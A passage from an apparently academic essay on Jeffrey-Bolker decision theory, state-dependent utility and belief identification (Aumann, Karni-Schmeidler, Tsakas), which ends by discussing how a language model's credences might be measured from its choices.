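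The weights in the formula are conditional on the proposition under evaluation, which lets agents describe their decisions more naturally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit. She cares how long she will live, but she can't use lengths of life as Savage's states because they depend on whether she smokes. She would have to use something like her body's propensity to react to smoking. Jeffrey's formula uses her credences in a long life given that she smokes and given that she quits. It doesn't require the sure-thing principle, which is implausible when acts affect the probabilities of states. She also doesn't have to rank acts she considers impossible.

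Someone who prefers the news that $A$ is true to the news that $B$ is true need not prefer the news that $B$ is false to the news that $A$ is false. Jeffrey's example is a person who prefers death to dishonour and intends to act on this preference. With the probabilities and values Jeffrey chooses, death tomorrow has a desirability of 0.5 and dishonour today −2.9, but being alive tomorrow has 6.8 and escaping dishonour today only 5.5. The news that he will be alive is better because it makes it almost certain that he has also escaped dishonour, while the news that he has escaped dishonour leaves an even chance that he will die.

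### Recovering a credence

The two weights in the desirability formula add up to 1, so we can solve it for the agent's credence. If $A$ and $B$ are not equally desirable,

$$P(A \mid A \vee B) = \frac{\mathrm{des}(A \vee B) - \mathrm{des}(B)}{\mathrm{des}(A) - \mathrm{des}(B)}$$

Suppose Brook and Cole are the only candidates for mayor. For Ann, the news that Brook will win has a desirability of 10, the news that Cole will win has 2, and the news that one or the other will win has 5. Her credence that Brook will win, given that one of them does, is (5 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.375. Her unconditional credence that Brook will win is the same if she is certain that one of them will win, and lower if she thinks the election might be cancelled.

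Now suppose a poll raises that credence to 0.6. The news that one of them will win then has a desirability of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, although Ann likes each candidate as much as before. Schwarz points out this effect in *A note on the scaling of desirability*. Because of it, the desirability of a disjunction carries information about the agent's beliefs.

Like Ramsey's formula, this one divides one difference in utility by another. But Ramsey's middle term was the value of a gamble, which someone has to offer or the agent has to imagine being offered. Broome notes that such gambles can be causally impossible. Measuring utilities with a coin might require a gamble in which tomorrow's weather is fine if the coin lands heads, but no coin can determine the weather. In Ann's case, the middle term is the value of the proposition that Brook or Cole will win. Each candidate keeps the probability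 that Ann already assigns, and she doesn't have to imagine any change in how the world works.

We began this calculation with numerical desirabilities, but an agent supplies only a ranking. Bolker worked out which conditions the ranking must meet for suitable numbers to exist.

### The axioms and Bolker's theorem

The propositions must form a Boolean algebra, which means that if it contains $A$ and $B$, it also contains "not $A$" and "$A$ or $B$". The algebra must be complete, so that it also contains disjunctions of infinitely many propositions. It must also be atomless, which means that every proposition except the impossible one divides into more specific propositions. As with Savage's P6, imagined coin tosses can supply the divisions. No proposition in the algebra describes a single possible world in full, because such a proposition couldn't be divided.

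The agent ranks every proposition in the algebra except the impossible one. The ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous. Continuity means that if a sequence of ever broader (or ever narrower) propositions converges on $A$, and $A$ ranks strictly between $B$ and $C$, then from some point on the members of the sequence also rank between $B$ and $C$.

The averaging axiom covers disjunctions. For incompatible $A$ and $B$,

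$$A \succ B \text{ implies } A \succ (A \vee B) \succ B, \quad \text{and} \quad A \sim B \text{ implies } A \sim (A \vee B) \sim B$$

If Ann prefers Brook to Cole, the news that one of them will win must be worse than the news that Brook will and better than the news that Cole will. The axiom also excludes propositions with a credence of zero, because if Ann's credence in Cole winning were zero, the news that one of them will win would be as welcome as the news that Brook will.

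The purpose of the impartiality axiom is less obvious. Suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ are pairwise incompatible, and $A \sim B$ but not $A \sim C$. The axiom requires that if $(A \vee C) \sim (B \vee C)$, then $(A \vee D) \sim (B \vee D)$ for every $D$ incompatible with both $A$ and $B$.

In a different election with three candidates, Ann doesn't mind whether Evans or Ford wins, but would be happier with Grant. If she thinks Ford is more likely to win than Evans, then "Evans or Grant" is better news than "Ford or Grant", because it leaves Grant with the better chance. If she is indifferent between these two pieces of news, she must think Evans and Ford equally likely to win. The comparison therefore tests whether two equally desirable propositions are equally probable. The credence-recovery formula can't be used here because it would divide by zero. Impartiality requires the test to give the same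 answer whichever third proposition we use.

Jeffrey admitted that the impartiality axiom "is there because we need it". Broome finds it unsatisfactory that we can explain the axiom only by assuming what it is supposed to help prove, that desirability is a probability-weighted average. But he thinks Savage's P4, which requires that the preference between bets on two events not depend on the prize, is no better off. In *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, Bolker explains that averaging and continuity are enough to derive a numerical scale, but they permit rankings that don't come from any combination of credences and utilities. Impartiality excludes exactly those rankings.

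Bolker proved the existence theorem in 1966, in *Functions resembling quotients of measures*, and interpreted it for philosophers the next year in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*. If an agent's preferences satisfy all these conditions, there are a probability function $P$ and a function $v$, both defined on the algebra, such that

$$A \succsim B \iff \frac{v(A)}{P(A)} \geq \frac{v(B)}{P(B)}$$

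The desirability of $A$ is $v(A)/P(A)$. Like a probability, $v$ is additive, so $v(A \vee B) = v(A) + v(B)$ when $A$ and $B$ are incompatible, but it can be negative.

### One ordering, many credences

Savage's theorem fixes the agent's probability function, but Bolker's usually doesn't. Since $P$ and $v$ are both additive, so is any weighted sum of them. We can therefore replace $v$ with $av + bP$ and $P$ with $cv + dP$, for suitable numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. Dividing the first by the second gives the new desirabilities:

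$$\mathrm{des}' = \frac{a\,\mathrm{des} + b}{c\,\mathrm{des} + d}, \qquad P' = P\,(c\,\mathrm{des} + d)$$

By Bolker's uniqueness theorem, the new pair represents the same preferences if and only if three conditions hold. In these conditions, $\top$ is the tautology, which is true whatever happens, so learning it provides no news.

- $ad - bc > 0$, which keeps the propositions in the same order.
- $c\,\mathrm{des}(\top) + d = 1$, which keeps the total probability at 1.
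- $c\,\mathrm{des}(X) + d > 0$ for every proposition $X$ in the ranking, which keeps every probability positive.

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in $A$, that $\mathrm{des}(A) = 1$, and that $\mathrm{des}(\text{not-}A) = -1$. The tautology then has a desirability of 0. Now let $a = 1$, $b = 0$, $c = 0.5$ and $d = 1$. The first two conditions hold, and the third holds as long as no proposition has a desirability of −2 or less. The formulas give

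$$P'(A) = 0.5 \times (0.5 \times 1 + 1) = 0.75, \quad \mathrm{des}'(A) = \frac{1}{1.5} = \frac{2}{3}, \quad \mathrm{des}'(\text{not-}A) = \frac{-1}{0.5} = -2$$

| | First representation | Second representation |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in $A$ | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Desirability of $A$ | 1 | 2/3 |
| Desirability of the tautology | 0 | 0 |
| Desirability of not-$A$ | −1 | −2 |

The order is the same in both columns, and so is the order of every other proposition in the algebra. The second column also satisfies the desirability formula, since 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × (−2) = 0. With its desirabilities, the credence-recovery formula gives (0 + 2)/(2/3 + 2) = 0.75, whereas with the first column's it gives 0.5. The formula is correct in both cases, but the credence it gives depends on which desirabilities we use, and the agent's preferences don't determine which to use.

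Setting $c = -0.5$ instead gives $P'(A) = 0.25$, provided that no proposition has a desirability of 2 or more. The same preferences can then fit both an agent who thinks $A$ three times as likely as not-$A$ and one who thinks it a third as likely.

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, describe the freedom in Bolker's theorem too narrowly. They allow only a change of zero and unit for utility and a rescaling of the probabilities by a constant. In the example, the three desirabilities are evenly spaced in the first column but not in the second, whereas a change of zero and unit would have kept them evenly spaced.

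Preferences still fix some credences exactly. If a proposition is as desirable as the tautology, which carries no news, the second condition implies that the transformation multiplies its probability by 1, so every representation gives it the same credence. If two propositions are equally desirable, the transformation multiplies both probabilities by the same number, so their ratio is the same in every representation. The ratio can vary only when the agent prefers one proposition to the other.

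### When the credences become unique

The more widely the agent's desirabilities range, the less freedom there is in assigning credences. Suppose that in the first representation the desirabilities fill the whole range between −2 and 2 without reaching either end. The third condition then lets $c$ be anything from −0.5 to 0.5, so the agent's credence in $A$ could be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. If they fill the range between −10 and 10, $c$ must be between −0.1 and 0.1, and the credence between 0.45 and 0.55. If they are unbounded both above and below, only $c = 0$ is possible, so the credences are unique and the desirabilities are fixed except for their zero and unit, as in Savage's theorem. If they are unbounded in only one direction, other values of $c$ remain possible.

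Philosophers dispute whether an agent could reasonably have unbounded preferences. Joyce thinks not, because of the St Petersburg paradox, in which a gamble offers ever larger prizes with ever smaller probabilities, so that its expected utility is infinite. Broome replies that constructing this gamble requires us to choose the prizes' probabilities, which Jeffrey's theory doesn't permit. But he concedes that nobody has given an intuitive account of what makes preferences unbounded. Having no best and no worst proposition is necessary for unboundedness but not sufficient. No finite set of comparisons could show that an agent's desirabilities have no limit.

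Joyce instead thinks the lack of uniqueness correctly shows that preferences don't fully determine an agent's beliefs. If they did, an agent with moderate desires couldn't have opinions about the relative likelihood of some very good and very bad propositions, but could acquire them by coming to care more, which Joyce finds absurd. A Buddhist who has extinguished all desire can still think that some events are unlikely. On Joyce's view, rival theories secure uniqueness only by assuming preferences over an implausibly large set of prospects.

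Joyce therefore proposes adding a second ranking, which orders propositions by how confident the agent is in them. This ranking must satisfy de Finetti's axioms for comparative probability, which include completeness, transitivity and the condition on adding disjoint events that we met in Savage's ranking. It must also satisfy conditions from the mathematician Villegas that make it continuous and indefinitely divisible. Villegas proved that exactly one probability function then fits the ranking. If the agent's preferences and confidence cohere, that function and the preferences together fix the desirabilities up to the choice of zero and unit.

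If the preferences already satisfy Bolker's axioms, one extra judgement can be enough to fix the credences. Suppose the agent in the table is equally confident in $A$ and not-$A$. This rules out the second representation, which gives them 0.75 and 0.25, and only $c = 0$ makes them equal. But this is a judgement of confidence, not a preference, so anyone who relies on it has given up the claim that preferences alone fix credences.

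Richard Bradley's remedy keeps to preferences but gives the agent more to rank. Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, adds conditional prospects, such as "if it rains tomorrow, the trip to the seaside will be cancelled". If the tautology has a desirability of 0, the prospect that $C$ is true if $A$ is, and $D$ is true if $A$ isn't, has the desirability

$$P(A)\,\mathrm{des}(A \text{ and } C) + P(\text{not-}A)\,\mathrm{des}(\text{not-}A \text{ and } D)$$

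In the table's first representation, let "$A$ and $C$" have a desirability of −0.5 and "not-$A$ and $D$" have 0.5. The conditional prospect then has a desirability of 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0, so the agent should be indifferent between it and no news. In the second representation, the two desirabilities become −2/3 and 0.4, and the conditional prospect has 0.75 × (−2/3) + 0.25 × 0.4 = −0.4, so the agent should prefer no news. The two representations rank all ordinary propositions the same way but rank the conditional prospect differently, so we can use the agent's preference to choose between them. Bradley proves that, given suitable axioms for conditionals, the credences are unique and the desirabilities are unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

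This result has two drawbacks. Bradley's theory equates an agent's credence in "if $A$ then $C$" with their credence in $C$ given $A$. David Lewis and others proved that this equation has absurd consequences if conditionals obey the same logic as ordinary propositions, so Bradley gives them a different logic. Conditional prospects also bring back some of the oddity that Jeffrey had removed, because "If this coin lands heads, tomorrow will be fine" describes much the same connection as the gamble that Broome thought causally impossible.

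### Welcome news and good decisions

Desirability measures how good it would be to learn that a proposition is true, which is not always a guide to what to do. Broome discusses a case in which you and your twin must each act nice or nasty. If both of you act nice, you each get 5, and if both act nasty, you each get 1. If only one acts nasty, that one gets 7 and the other gets nothing. Neither can influence the other, but you think so alike that you will probably act the same way. If the probability that you act the same way is 0.9, acting nice has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, while acting nasty has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. Yet you get more by acting nasty, whatever your twin does.

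Most people conclude that a self-interested agent should act nasty, and they treat this example as an objection to Jeffrey's theory as a theory of decision. Broome defends the theory as a theory of valuation, since you would be right to be pleased to learn that you were going to act nice. Joyce similarly keeps it as an account of rational belief and desire and leaves the choice of acts to a further theory.

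Elliott thinks this makes the theorem less useful to philosophers who want to explain beliefs in terms of behaviour. Savage's preferences are dispositions to choose, while Jeffrey's are desires, which are themselves mental states. It is widely accepted that people act in ways that tend to bring about what they want, given what they believe, but much less obvious that they value arbitrary propositions at the weighted averages Jeffrey's formula requires. Elliott also points out that the theorem doesn't specify which propositions belong in the algebra. If we include every proposition we can describe, we may attribute credences to the agent about matters on which it has none.

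### Sentences as options

These complaints have less force when the agent is a language model that only reads and writes text. Savage dismissed direct questions about probability as mere talk, but such a model can only respond with text, whether we ask it about bets or about news. To test it with Savage's acts, we have to describe prizes it may have no use for and combinations of states and outcomes that may be impossible. Jeffrey's options are propositions, which we can put to a model in ordinary sentences. We can join those sentences with "or" to form the disjunctions that the averaging axiom and the credence-recovery formula require.

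Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used prompts much like this in *Utility Engineering*. They gave language models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They presented the descriptions as observations about the state of the world, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and allowed only the answers "A" and "B" (a forced choice). The question's wording is close to Joyce's definition of preference as what the agent would rather learn. They fitted utilities to the answers but did not derive credences from them, although one of their tests, on lotteries with unstated probabilities, compares the value of an election result with the values of the ways it could come about.

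The theory can also include propositions about the agent itself. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues for the theory on this ground. Because an agent is part of the physical world, the essay argues, a decision theory should cover every proposition the agent can entertain, including those about its own acts and beliefs, and should not make the agent rank anything it considers impossible. The essay concludes that Savage's framework fails to meet either requirement. A language model's ranking could likewise include "I will answer A" alongside propositions about elections and parrots.

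Two sentences can express the same proposition, and if a model ranks them differently, that proposition has no single place in its ordering. Disjunctions are also easy to misread. "You receive a parrot or a dog" may sound like an offer to choose between them, which could be better than either alone. Jeffrey's formula requires the disjunction to mean that one of the two will happen and the model has not been told which, so the prompt would have to make that clear.

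Nobody appears to have fully applied the theory to a language model. Andrews proposes to evaluate models with other representation theorems: de Finetti's on betting, Afriat's on choices within a budget, and Echenique and Saito's on investment under uncertainty. London and Mohseni use Jeffrey and Bolker's framework to study mathematically when agents who are unsure of their own values gain by refining them before they act. They count artificial agents among those who may be unsure, but they don't test any model.

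A full application would need a model's rankings of many propositions and their disjunctions, and tests of averaging and impartiality. No finite list of sentences forms an atomless algebra, so the results could support Bolker's axioms without establishing them. Averaging would be the natural axiom to test first because it needs only three comparisons per pair of propositions. If a model prefers "Brook wins" to "Cole wins" but ranks "Brook or Cole wins" above both, the recovery formula gives the model a credence greater than 1.

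## State-dependent utility and the limits of uniqueness

Bolker's theorem only partly fixes an agent's credences, while Savage's fixes them only if every outcome has the same utility in every state. If utilities can vary with the state, as the value of money did for Ann when rain meant paying for a taxi, an agent's preferences among acts are compatible with almost any credences.

### Other credences for the same choices

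Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a short proof for a finite number of states. Start with credences $p(s)$ and a utility function $u$ that represent the agent's preferences, and assume that no state has a probability of zero. Now pick any other probability function $q$ that gives every state a positive probability, and define a new utility for each state:

$$u_s(x) = \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(x)$$

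For every act $f$,

$$\sum_s q(s)\,u_s(f(s)) = \sum_s q(s)\,\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(f(s)) = \sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s))$$

The $q(s)$ cancels, so every act keeps its old expected utility and the agent's ranking of acts stays the same.

Suppose Ann thinks rain and dry weather equally likely, and $x$ dollars has a utility of $x$ to her in either case. Her choices fit a credence of 0.8 in rain just as well:

| | Credence in rain | Utility of $x$ dollars in rain | Credence in dry weather | Utility of $x$ dollars in dry weather |
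|---|---|---|---|---|
| First representation | 0.5 | $x$ | 0.5 | $x$ |
| Second representation | 0.8 | $0.625x$ | 0.2 | $2.5x$ |

A ticket that pays 10 dollars if it rains and 4 if it doesn't is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 in the first representation. In the second it is worth 0.8 × 6.25 + 0.2 × 10, which is also 7. Ann's choices determine only the product of credence and utility in each state, here $0.5x$, and we can divide that product between the two factors however we like.

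Tsakas (2025) points out in *Belief identification by proxy* that we can also add a constant to all the utilities in one state. This changes the expected utility of every act by the same amount, so Ann's bets don't show whether she would rather it rained.

### Aumann's example

Robert Aumann raised the problem in a letter to Savage of 8 January 1971, published in 1987. His example was a man whose wife is gravely ill. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2017) develops a version in which Mrs Smith must have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Mr Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and she wants his opinion of her chances. A decision theorist therefore offers him bets of up to 100 dollars on the operation's success or failure.

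What we can infer from Mr Smith's bets depends on how much money would be worth to him as a widower. Baccelli considers four possibilities, and in each of them $x$ dollars has a utility of $x$ if the operation succeeds.

In one case, Mr Smith would become more cautious if the operation failed, so that $x$ dollars would have a utility of $\sqrt{x}$ if it failed and $x$ if it succeeded. Suppose his credence in failure is 0.5, and he can bet either on failure or on an event that has a probability of 0.1 and can occur only if the operation succeeds. For a prize of 100 dollars he prefers to bet on the unlikely event, since 0.1 × 100 = 10 and 0.5 × 10 = 5. For a prize of 9 dollars he prefers to bet on failure, since 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. This violates P4, which requires that the size of the prize not affect which event he bets on.

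He might instead renounce worldly things if he failed, so that $x$ dollars would then have a utility of $-x$. He would rather bet on something impossible than on failure, because winning money after failing would make him worse off. This violates P3, since more money is better in one state and worse in the other.

The other two cases violate none of Savage's axioms. If failure would leave Mr Smith downhearted, so that he enjoyed everything half as much, $x$ dollars would then have a utility of $x/2$. With a credence of 0.5 in success, credence times utility is $0.5x$ for success and $0.25x$ for failure. In Savage's theorem, money has the same utility in both states, so the difference has to be in the probabilities, and success gets a probability of 2/3. Mrs Smith would therefore overestimate her chances. If failure would instead devastate Mr Smith so much that no sum of money made any difference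 to him, he would be indifferent between all bets given failure. Failure would then be a null event, with a probability of zero under Savage's theorem, although Mr Smith thinks it as likely as success.

P3 requires outcomes to keep their order from state to state. Given the other axioms, P4 also requires them to keep their relative spacing, so it excludes the cautious husband. Neither axiom requires the difference in utility between two outcomes to be as large in one state as in another. Rewriting Ann's utilities multiplies them by a positive number in each state, which preserves both order and relative spacing, so it can't violate either axiom.

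Savage's probability function is therefore unique only given the convention that utility is the same in every state. The economist Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, says that the axioms don't imply this convention and that it has no consequences for choice. An example from Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990), which Baccelli also recounts, shows how arbitrary the convention can be. Suppose a euro will be worth one pound if a referendum passes and two pounds if it fails, and someone is indifferent between winning a pound if it passes and winning a pound if it fails. If we treat the pound as having constant utility, their credence that it will pass is 1/2. But they must also be indifferent between winning two euros if it passes and one euro if it fails, so if we treat the euro as having constant utility, their credence is 1/3. Their preferences satisfy Savage's axioms whichever currency we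 use for the prizes.

Ramsey's method has the same difficulty at its first step. If both holidays were worth twice as much to the traveller when $p$ was true, his indifference between the two gambles on $p$ would fit a credence of 1/3 instead of 1/2. Ramsey has to assume that $p$ is ethically neutral, because the gambles can't establish it.

### Savage's reply

Savage answered Aumann much as he had answered the picnic objection, by describing the outcomes more fully. On this view, Mr Smith's prize is "50 dollars and the operation has failed", a different outcome from "50 dollars and the operation has succeeded". This brings back the problem of impossible constant acts. Baccelli adds that describing outcomes this way rules out state-dependent utility by definition, although economists who study insurance routinely assume that the value of money depends on a person's health. Savage granted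 that the problem was serious, but told Aumann he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

Some theorists see no problem to solve, because all the representations predict the same choices and we may as well use the simplest one. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, replies that people often want to know someone's beliefs for reasons other than predicting that person's choices. An investor who asks a property expert about future house prices wants to use the answer in her own decisions, and may not care whether the expert buys a house. Mrs Smith is in the same position, since she may have the operation if she thinks the chance of success is 2/3 and decline it if she thinks the chance is 1/2.

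### Adding hypothetical preferences

Karni and Schmeidler separate credence from utility by collecting a second set of preferences. Mr Smith first bets in the usual way, which gives the product of credence and utility for each state. He then ranks lotteries over outcomes such as "100 dollars and the operation has succeeded". Each lottery specifies the probability that the operation has succeeded, so his own credence doesn't affect the ranking.

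Suppose Mr Smith's best outcome, "100 dollars and success", has a utility of 100, and his worst, "no money and failure", has a utility of 0. If he is indifferent between "no money and success" for certain and a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 20 per cent chance of the worst, then "no money and success" has a utility of 80. If he is also indifferent between "100 dollars and failure" for certain and a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 90 per cent chance of the worst, then "100 dollars and failure" has a utility of 10. So 100 dollars adds 20 to his utility if the operation succeeds but only 10 if it fails.

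Suppose that, in the ordinary bets, he is indifferent between receiving 50 dollars if the operation succeeds and 100 dollars if it fails. If, within each state, the value of money is proportional to the amount, each prize adds 10 to his utility, so his credence in success is 0.5, whereas Savage's convention would give 2/3.

The method requires the hypothetical ranking and the ordinary bets to order prizes the same way within each state. It can then recover the credences of the cautious, ascetic and downhearted husbands. For the devastated husband, it can establish that he ignores bets on failure because money would mean nothing to him, not because he thinks failure impossible. But it can't recover his credence, because no prize makes a difference to him in that state.

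Nobody could face some of these choices. Mr Smith can't choose between his wife's having survived and her having died. Baccelli points out that different beliefs wouldn't make this choice possible, because one option presupposes that Mr Smith is certain she survived and the other that he is certain she died. The extra data are therefore judgements of preference rather than choices, which is a large concession for anyone who hopes, as Savage did, to derive beliefs from behaviour. Baccelli thinks the concession is unavoidable when the agent maximises expected utility and has no influence over the state.

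### Letting the agent influence the state

Jacques Drèze, an economist who worked on the problem from 1961, turned to agents who can influence which state occurs. An archer who will receive 100 dollars for missing a target may miss it on purpose, so his bets reveal little about how good his aim is. But influence also makes the probability of a state depend on the act, because the agent will try harder to bring about a state in which that act pays well. Baccelli explains how this dependence can rule out the alternative representations.

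A student might have credence 0.5 that she will pass an exam if she has accepted one bet, and 0.8 if she has accepted another that pays more for passing. Rewriting the first pair of credences, 0.5 and 0.5, as 0.8 and 0.2 requires multiplying the credence in passing by 1.6 and the credence in failing by 0.4. If the value of money in each state doesn't depend on which bet she has accepted, the same multipliers must apply to the second pair. They turn 0.8 and 0.2 into 1.28 and 0.08, which aren't probabilities because they add up to 1.36. Both pairs remain probabilities only if both multipliers are 1. In general, the credences are unique if the agent's acts produce as many linearly independent sets of probabilities as there are states, meaning that no set is a weighted sum of the others.

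This result assumes that influencing her chances is no burden to the student, or at least is equally burdensome however she does it. It also assumes that the way her utilities vary with the state doesn't depend on the act. Baccelli admits that this second assumption is comparable to the one it replaces, though weaker. The method doesn't work in Mrs Smith's case, because her husband has no influence over the operation.

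The same reasoning applies to the Ellsberg choices if the agent follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule of valuing each act at its worst expected utility. If the agent's credence in rain ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, they use 0.4 to evaluate a bet on rain and 0.6 to evaluate a bet on dry weather. These are two independent sets of probabilities for two states, so under Baccelli's assumptions the agent's choices fix the range, even though the agent can't influence the weather. Oddly, this method doesn't work for an agent who obeys all of Savage's axioms, because they use only one set of probabilities. Baccelli cautions, however, that a range derived this way may reflect a dislike of uncertainty as well as belief.

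### Tsakas's proxy

Tsakas keeps to ordinary bets but adds something else to bet on. In his example, a neurological disease has paralysed a woman's husband, who may recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs 10,000 dollars and pays 100,000 if he stays paralysed. If she buys it, she loses 10,000 if he recovers and gains 90,000 if he doesn't. If money is worth the same to her either way, her credence in his recovery is 0.9. But she may value money far more if he is well enough to enjoy it with her.

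Paying her to report her credence accurately would not solve the problem. The quadratic scoring rule, for example, pays a fixed sum minus a penalty that grows with the square of the error. If money is worth more to her when her husband recovers, she does best by reporting a probability of recovery higher than her credence, because that increases her payment in the state where she values money more.

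Now suppose the husband is taking part in a drug trial. The wife knows that he had an even chance of receiving the drug or a placebo, but not which he received. Tsakas calls the husband's treatment a proxy. An experimenter offers her some bets on the treatment that count only if he recovers, and others that count only if he stays paralysed. Within each group, all the payments come in the same health state, so the value she places on money in that state affects them equally and cancels out.

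Suppose these bets show that her credence that he received the drug is 0.8 if he recovers and 0.4 if he doesn't. Her overall credence that he received it must be 0.5, so her credence $r$ that he will recover satisfies

$$0.8r + 0.4(1-r) = 0.5$$

which gives $r = 0.25$. Her credence that he will recover and had the placebo is therefore 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Dividing by the 0.5 probability of the placebo gives a credence of 0.1 that he will recover if he had the placebo. A placebo has no effect on his recovery, so 0.1 is also her credence in his recovery without the trial. It follows from her attitude to the insurance that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers. With stakes that lopsided, the quadratic scoring rule would have led her to report 0.9.

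The method depends on four conditions. The wife must not care which treatment her husband had once she knows whether he has recovered. She must believe that the placebo makes no difference to his chances, accept the stated 50 per cent, and think that the treatment and his recovery are related. We can check only the last condition against her bets, and only if we already accept the first. Tsakas compares his approach to instrumental variables in statistics, which also replace an implausible assumption with one about a carefully chosen additional variable.

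If no trial is available, an experimenter can construct a proxy. Several experts predict whether the husband will recover, and the experimenter puts a green ball in an urn for each prediction of recovery and a red ball for each prediction of paralysis. The experimenter then adds equal numbers of green and red balls that represent no prediction. After drawing a ball, the experimenter tells the wife its colour and what share of the balls of that colour represent predictions. The proxy is whether the drawn ball represents a prediction. The wife only has to believe that the experts' predictions carry some information, not that the experts are reliable.

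Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, describes a method that uses a single extra choice to find the direction of an error in a reported belief, but not its size. Suppose a voter has reported a probability that the Democratic candidate will win, with a prize for accuracy. The experimenter then offers a choice between two coin tosses. The first yields either both the prize and a donation to the Democrat's campaign or neither, and the second yields exactly one of the two. The donation makes a Democratic victory somewhat more likely, so a voter who values the prize more if the Democrat wins will want the prize and the donation to come together and will choose the first toss. Such a voter will also have reported too high a probability. Choosing the second toss indicates that the report was too low, and indifference indicates that it was accurate.

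### What Jeffrey's theory avoids

Jeffrey's theory doesn't need to assume that money is worth the same in every state. "100 dollars and the operation has succeeded" and "100 dollars and the operation has failed" are separate propositions, each with its own desirability. Jeffrey's agent ranks items of news, so the outcomes that Karni and Schmeidler treat as hypothetical are ordinary objects of preference in his theory.

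Bolker's theorem gives weaker uniqueness than Savage's, but it leaves less freedom than state-dependent versions of Savage's representation do. Those versions let us set Ann's credence in rain to 0.8 whatever she feels about rain. Under Bolker's theorem, her preferences fix that credence if the news of rain is as welcome to her as the news of dry weather, and otherwise they limit how far it can vary. Karni and Schmeidler can remove the remaining freedom because their lotteries have stated probabilities, whereas Jeffrey's propositions have only the probabilities the agent gives them.

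### Credence or stake in a language model's choices

Applying these results to language models rests on argument, not experiment. People who rate a model's answers during training may object more to a missed danger than to a needless warning. If the trained model values outcomes at all, it may value having given a cautious answer more when the danger is real.

Suppose we describe a mole to a model and offer it one point for a correct bet that the mole is malignant, or one point for a correct bet that it is benign. The model is close to indifferent, since raising either payoff slightly makes it choose that bet. If a point is worth the same to it in both states, its credence that the mole is malignant is about 0.5. But if a point for detecting a cancer is worth four times as much to it as a point for correct reassurance, its credence is about 0.2. Its other bets about the mole fit both descriptions,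 so a patient can't learn from them how likely the model thinks cancer is, even though either description is enough to predict those bets.

The experimenter can decide how many points a language model receives in each state, but not how much the model values a point in each state. A prompt can add that points are equally valuable in both states, but it is unclear whether models act on such instructions. According to Tsakas, Karni has a method for estimating people's beliefs from bets with ever larger prizes. The method assumes that utility is bounded in each state, and it requires either enormous sums or hypothetical ones. An experimenter can offer a language model large prizes at no cost, but it is unclear whether a million points would mean more to the model than ten.

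Resetting the model is more useful, because it makes some hypothetical preferences observable. An experimenter can tell one instance that the mole has a 90 per cent chance of being malignant, tell another that the chance is 10 per cent, and record how each bets. With a person, we could usually only ask what they would do if they believed these things. But, as Baccelli reports, preferences under one stipulated set of probabilities at a time are not enough to fix credences. Karni and Schmeidler's method also requires comparisons between outcomes in different states, such as "a point, and the mole is malignant" and "a point, and the mole is benign", and resetting the model cannot turn these comparisons into bets.

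The model can still answer such a question as a forced choice, like those in Mazeika and colleagues' experiments. But the answer may reflect how people write about cancer and be unrelated to how the model bets. Requiring the two sets of preferences to agree within each state would detect some of these cases, but not a model that ranked prizes consistently within each state and misstated how the states compared.

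Drèze's method can reveal a model's credences only about things the model can affect. A model that writes software can influence whether its program passes a test, but no model can influence whether a mole is malignant. In the software case, the experimenter could vary the payoffs and observe how the model's work changes, but would have to assume that working harder doesn't lower the model's utility, or always lowers it by the same amount.

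Resets might also let us use a method that is impractical with people. The economist Jay Lu identifies an agent's beliefs from how often it makes each choice across many independent signals about the state. Tsakas objects that we can't collect such data about a single event, such as one presidential election. We can collect it from a language model by putting the same question to thousands of fresh instances, each with its own signal. But the method attributes the variation in choices to the signals, and a language model's choices also vary because of random sampling. The experimenter would have to remove or measure that randomness first.

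A proxy seems the most promising of these remedies, because an experimenter can write one into a prompt. Suppose the model receives a note stating that the mole is malignant, and is told that the note is equally likely to have come from a pathologist or a random generator. The model then bets on the source of the note, with some bets counting only if the mole is malignant and others only if it is benign. If these bets imply that the note came from the pathologist with probability 3/4 given a malignant mole and 1/3 given a benign one, the calculation for the drug trial gives the model a credence of 0.2 that the mole is malignant, before it learns anything from the note. This would settle the choice between 0.5 and 0.2 in the earlier example, whatever a point is worth to the model in each state.

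Such a result would depend on how the model treats the random note. A model may lean towards malignancy because the word is in its context window, even when the prompt explains that the note is meaningless. The experimenter can partly check for this by giving one instance no note and another a note that is certainly random, then comparing their bets on the mole. Unlike a person betting twice, the second instance doesn't remember the first round of bets. If the bets differ, the random note has changed the model's credences or its stakes, and the proxy fails.

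Small inconsistencies in a model's answers would also affect the result. If the first probability were 0.70 or 0.80 instead of 0.75, the calculated credence would be 0.27 or 0.14 instead of 0.2. If rewording the question changed the model's answers by that much, this method would not give it a precise credence, even if all of Tsakas's conditions held.

Tsakas also assumes that the agent has an actual belief, meaning one that exists whether or not anyone can derive it from choices. The proxy is a way of measuring that belief. Whether a language model has such a belief is part of the dispute. For readers who reject the assumption, Tsakas offers the alternative of defining the agent's belief as the probability that his axioms and the proxy make unique. A model could then have a credence in malignancy without any further fact about what it believes, but only if its choices formed a preference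 ordering that satisfied those axioms.

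## Whether language models have preferences at all

A representation theorem derives an agent's credences from its preferences, so it can't give a language model credences unless the model has preferences. Whether it does depends partly on what "preference" means. Philosophers and economists use the word in at least three senses, and a model could have preferences in one sense but not in another.

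### A disposition, an attitude or a pattern

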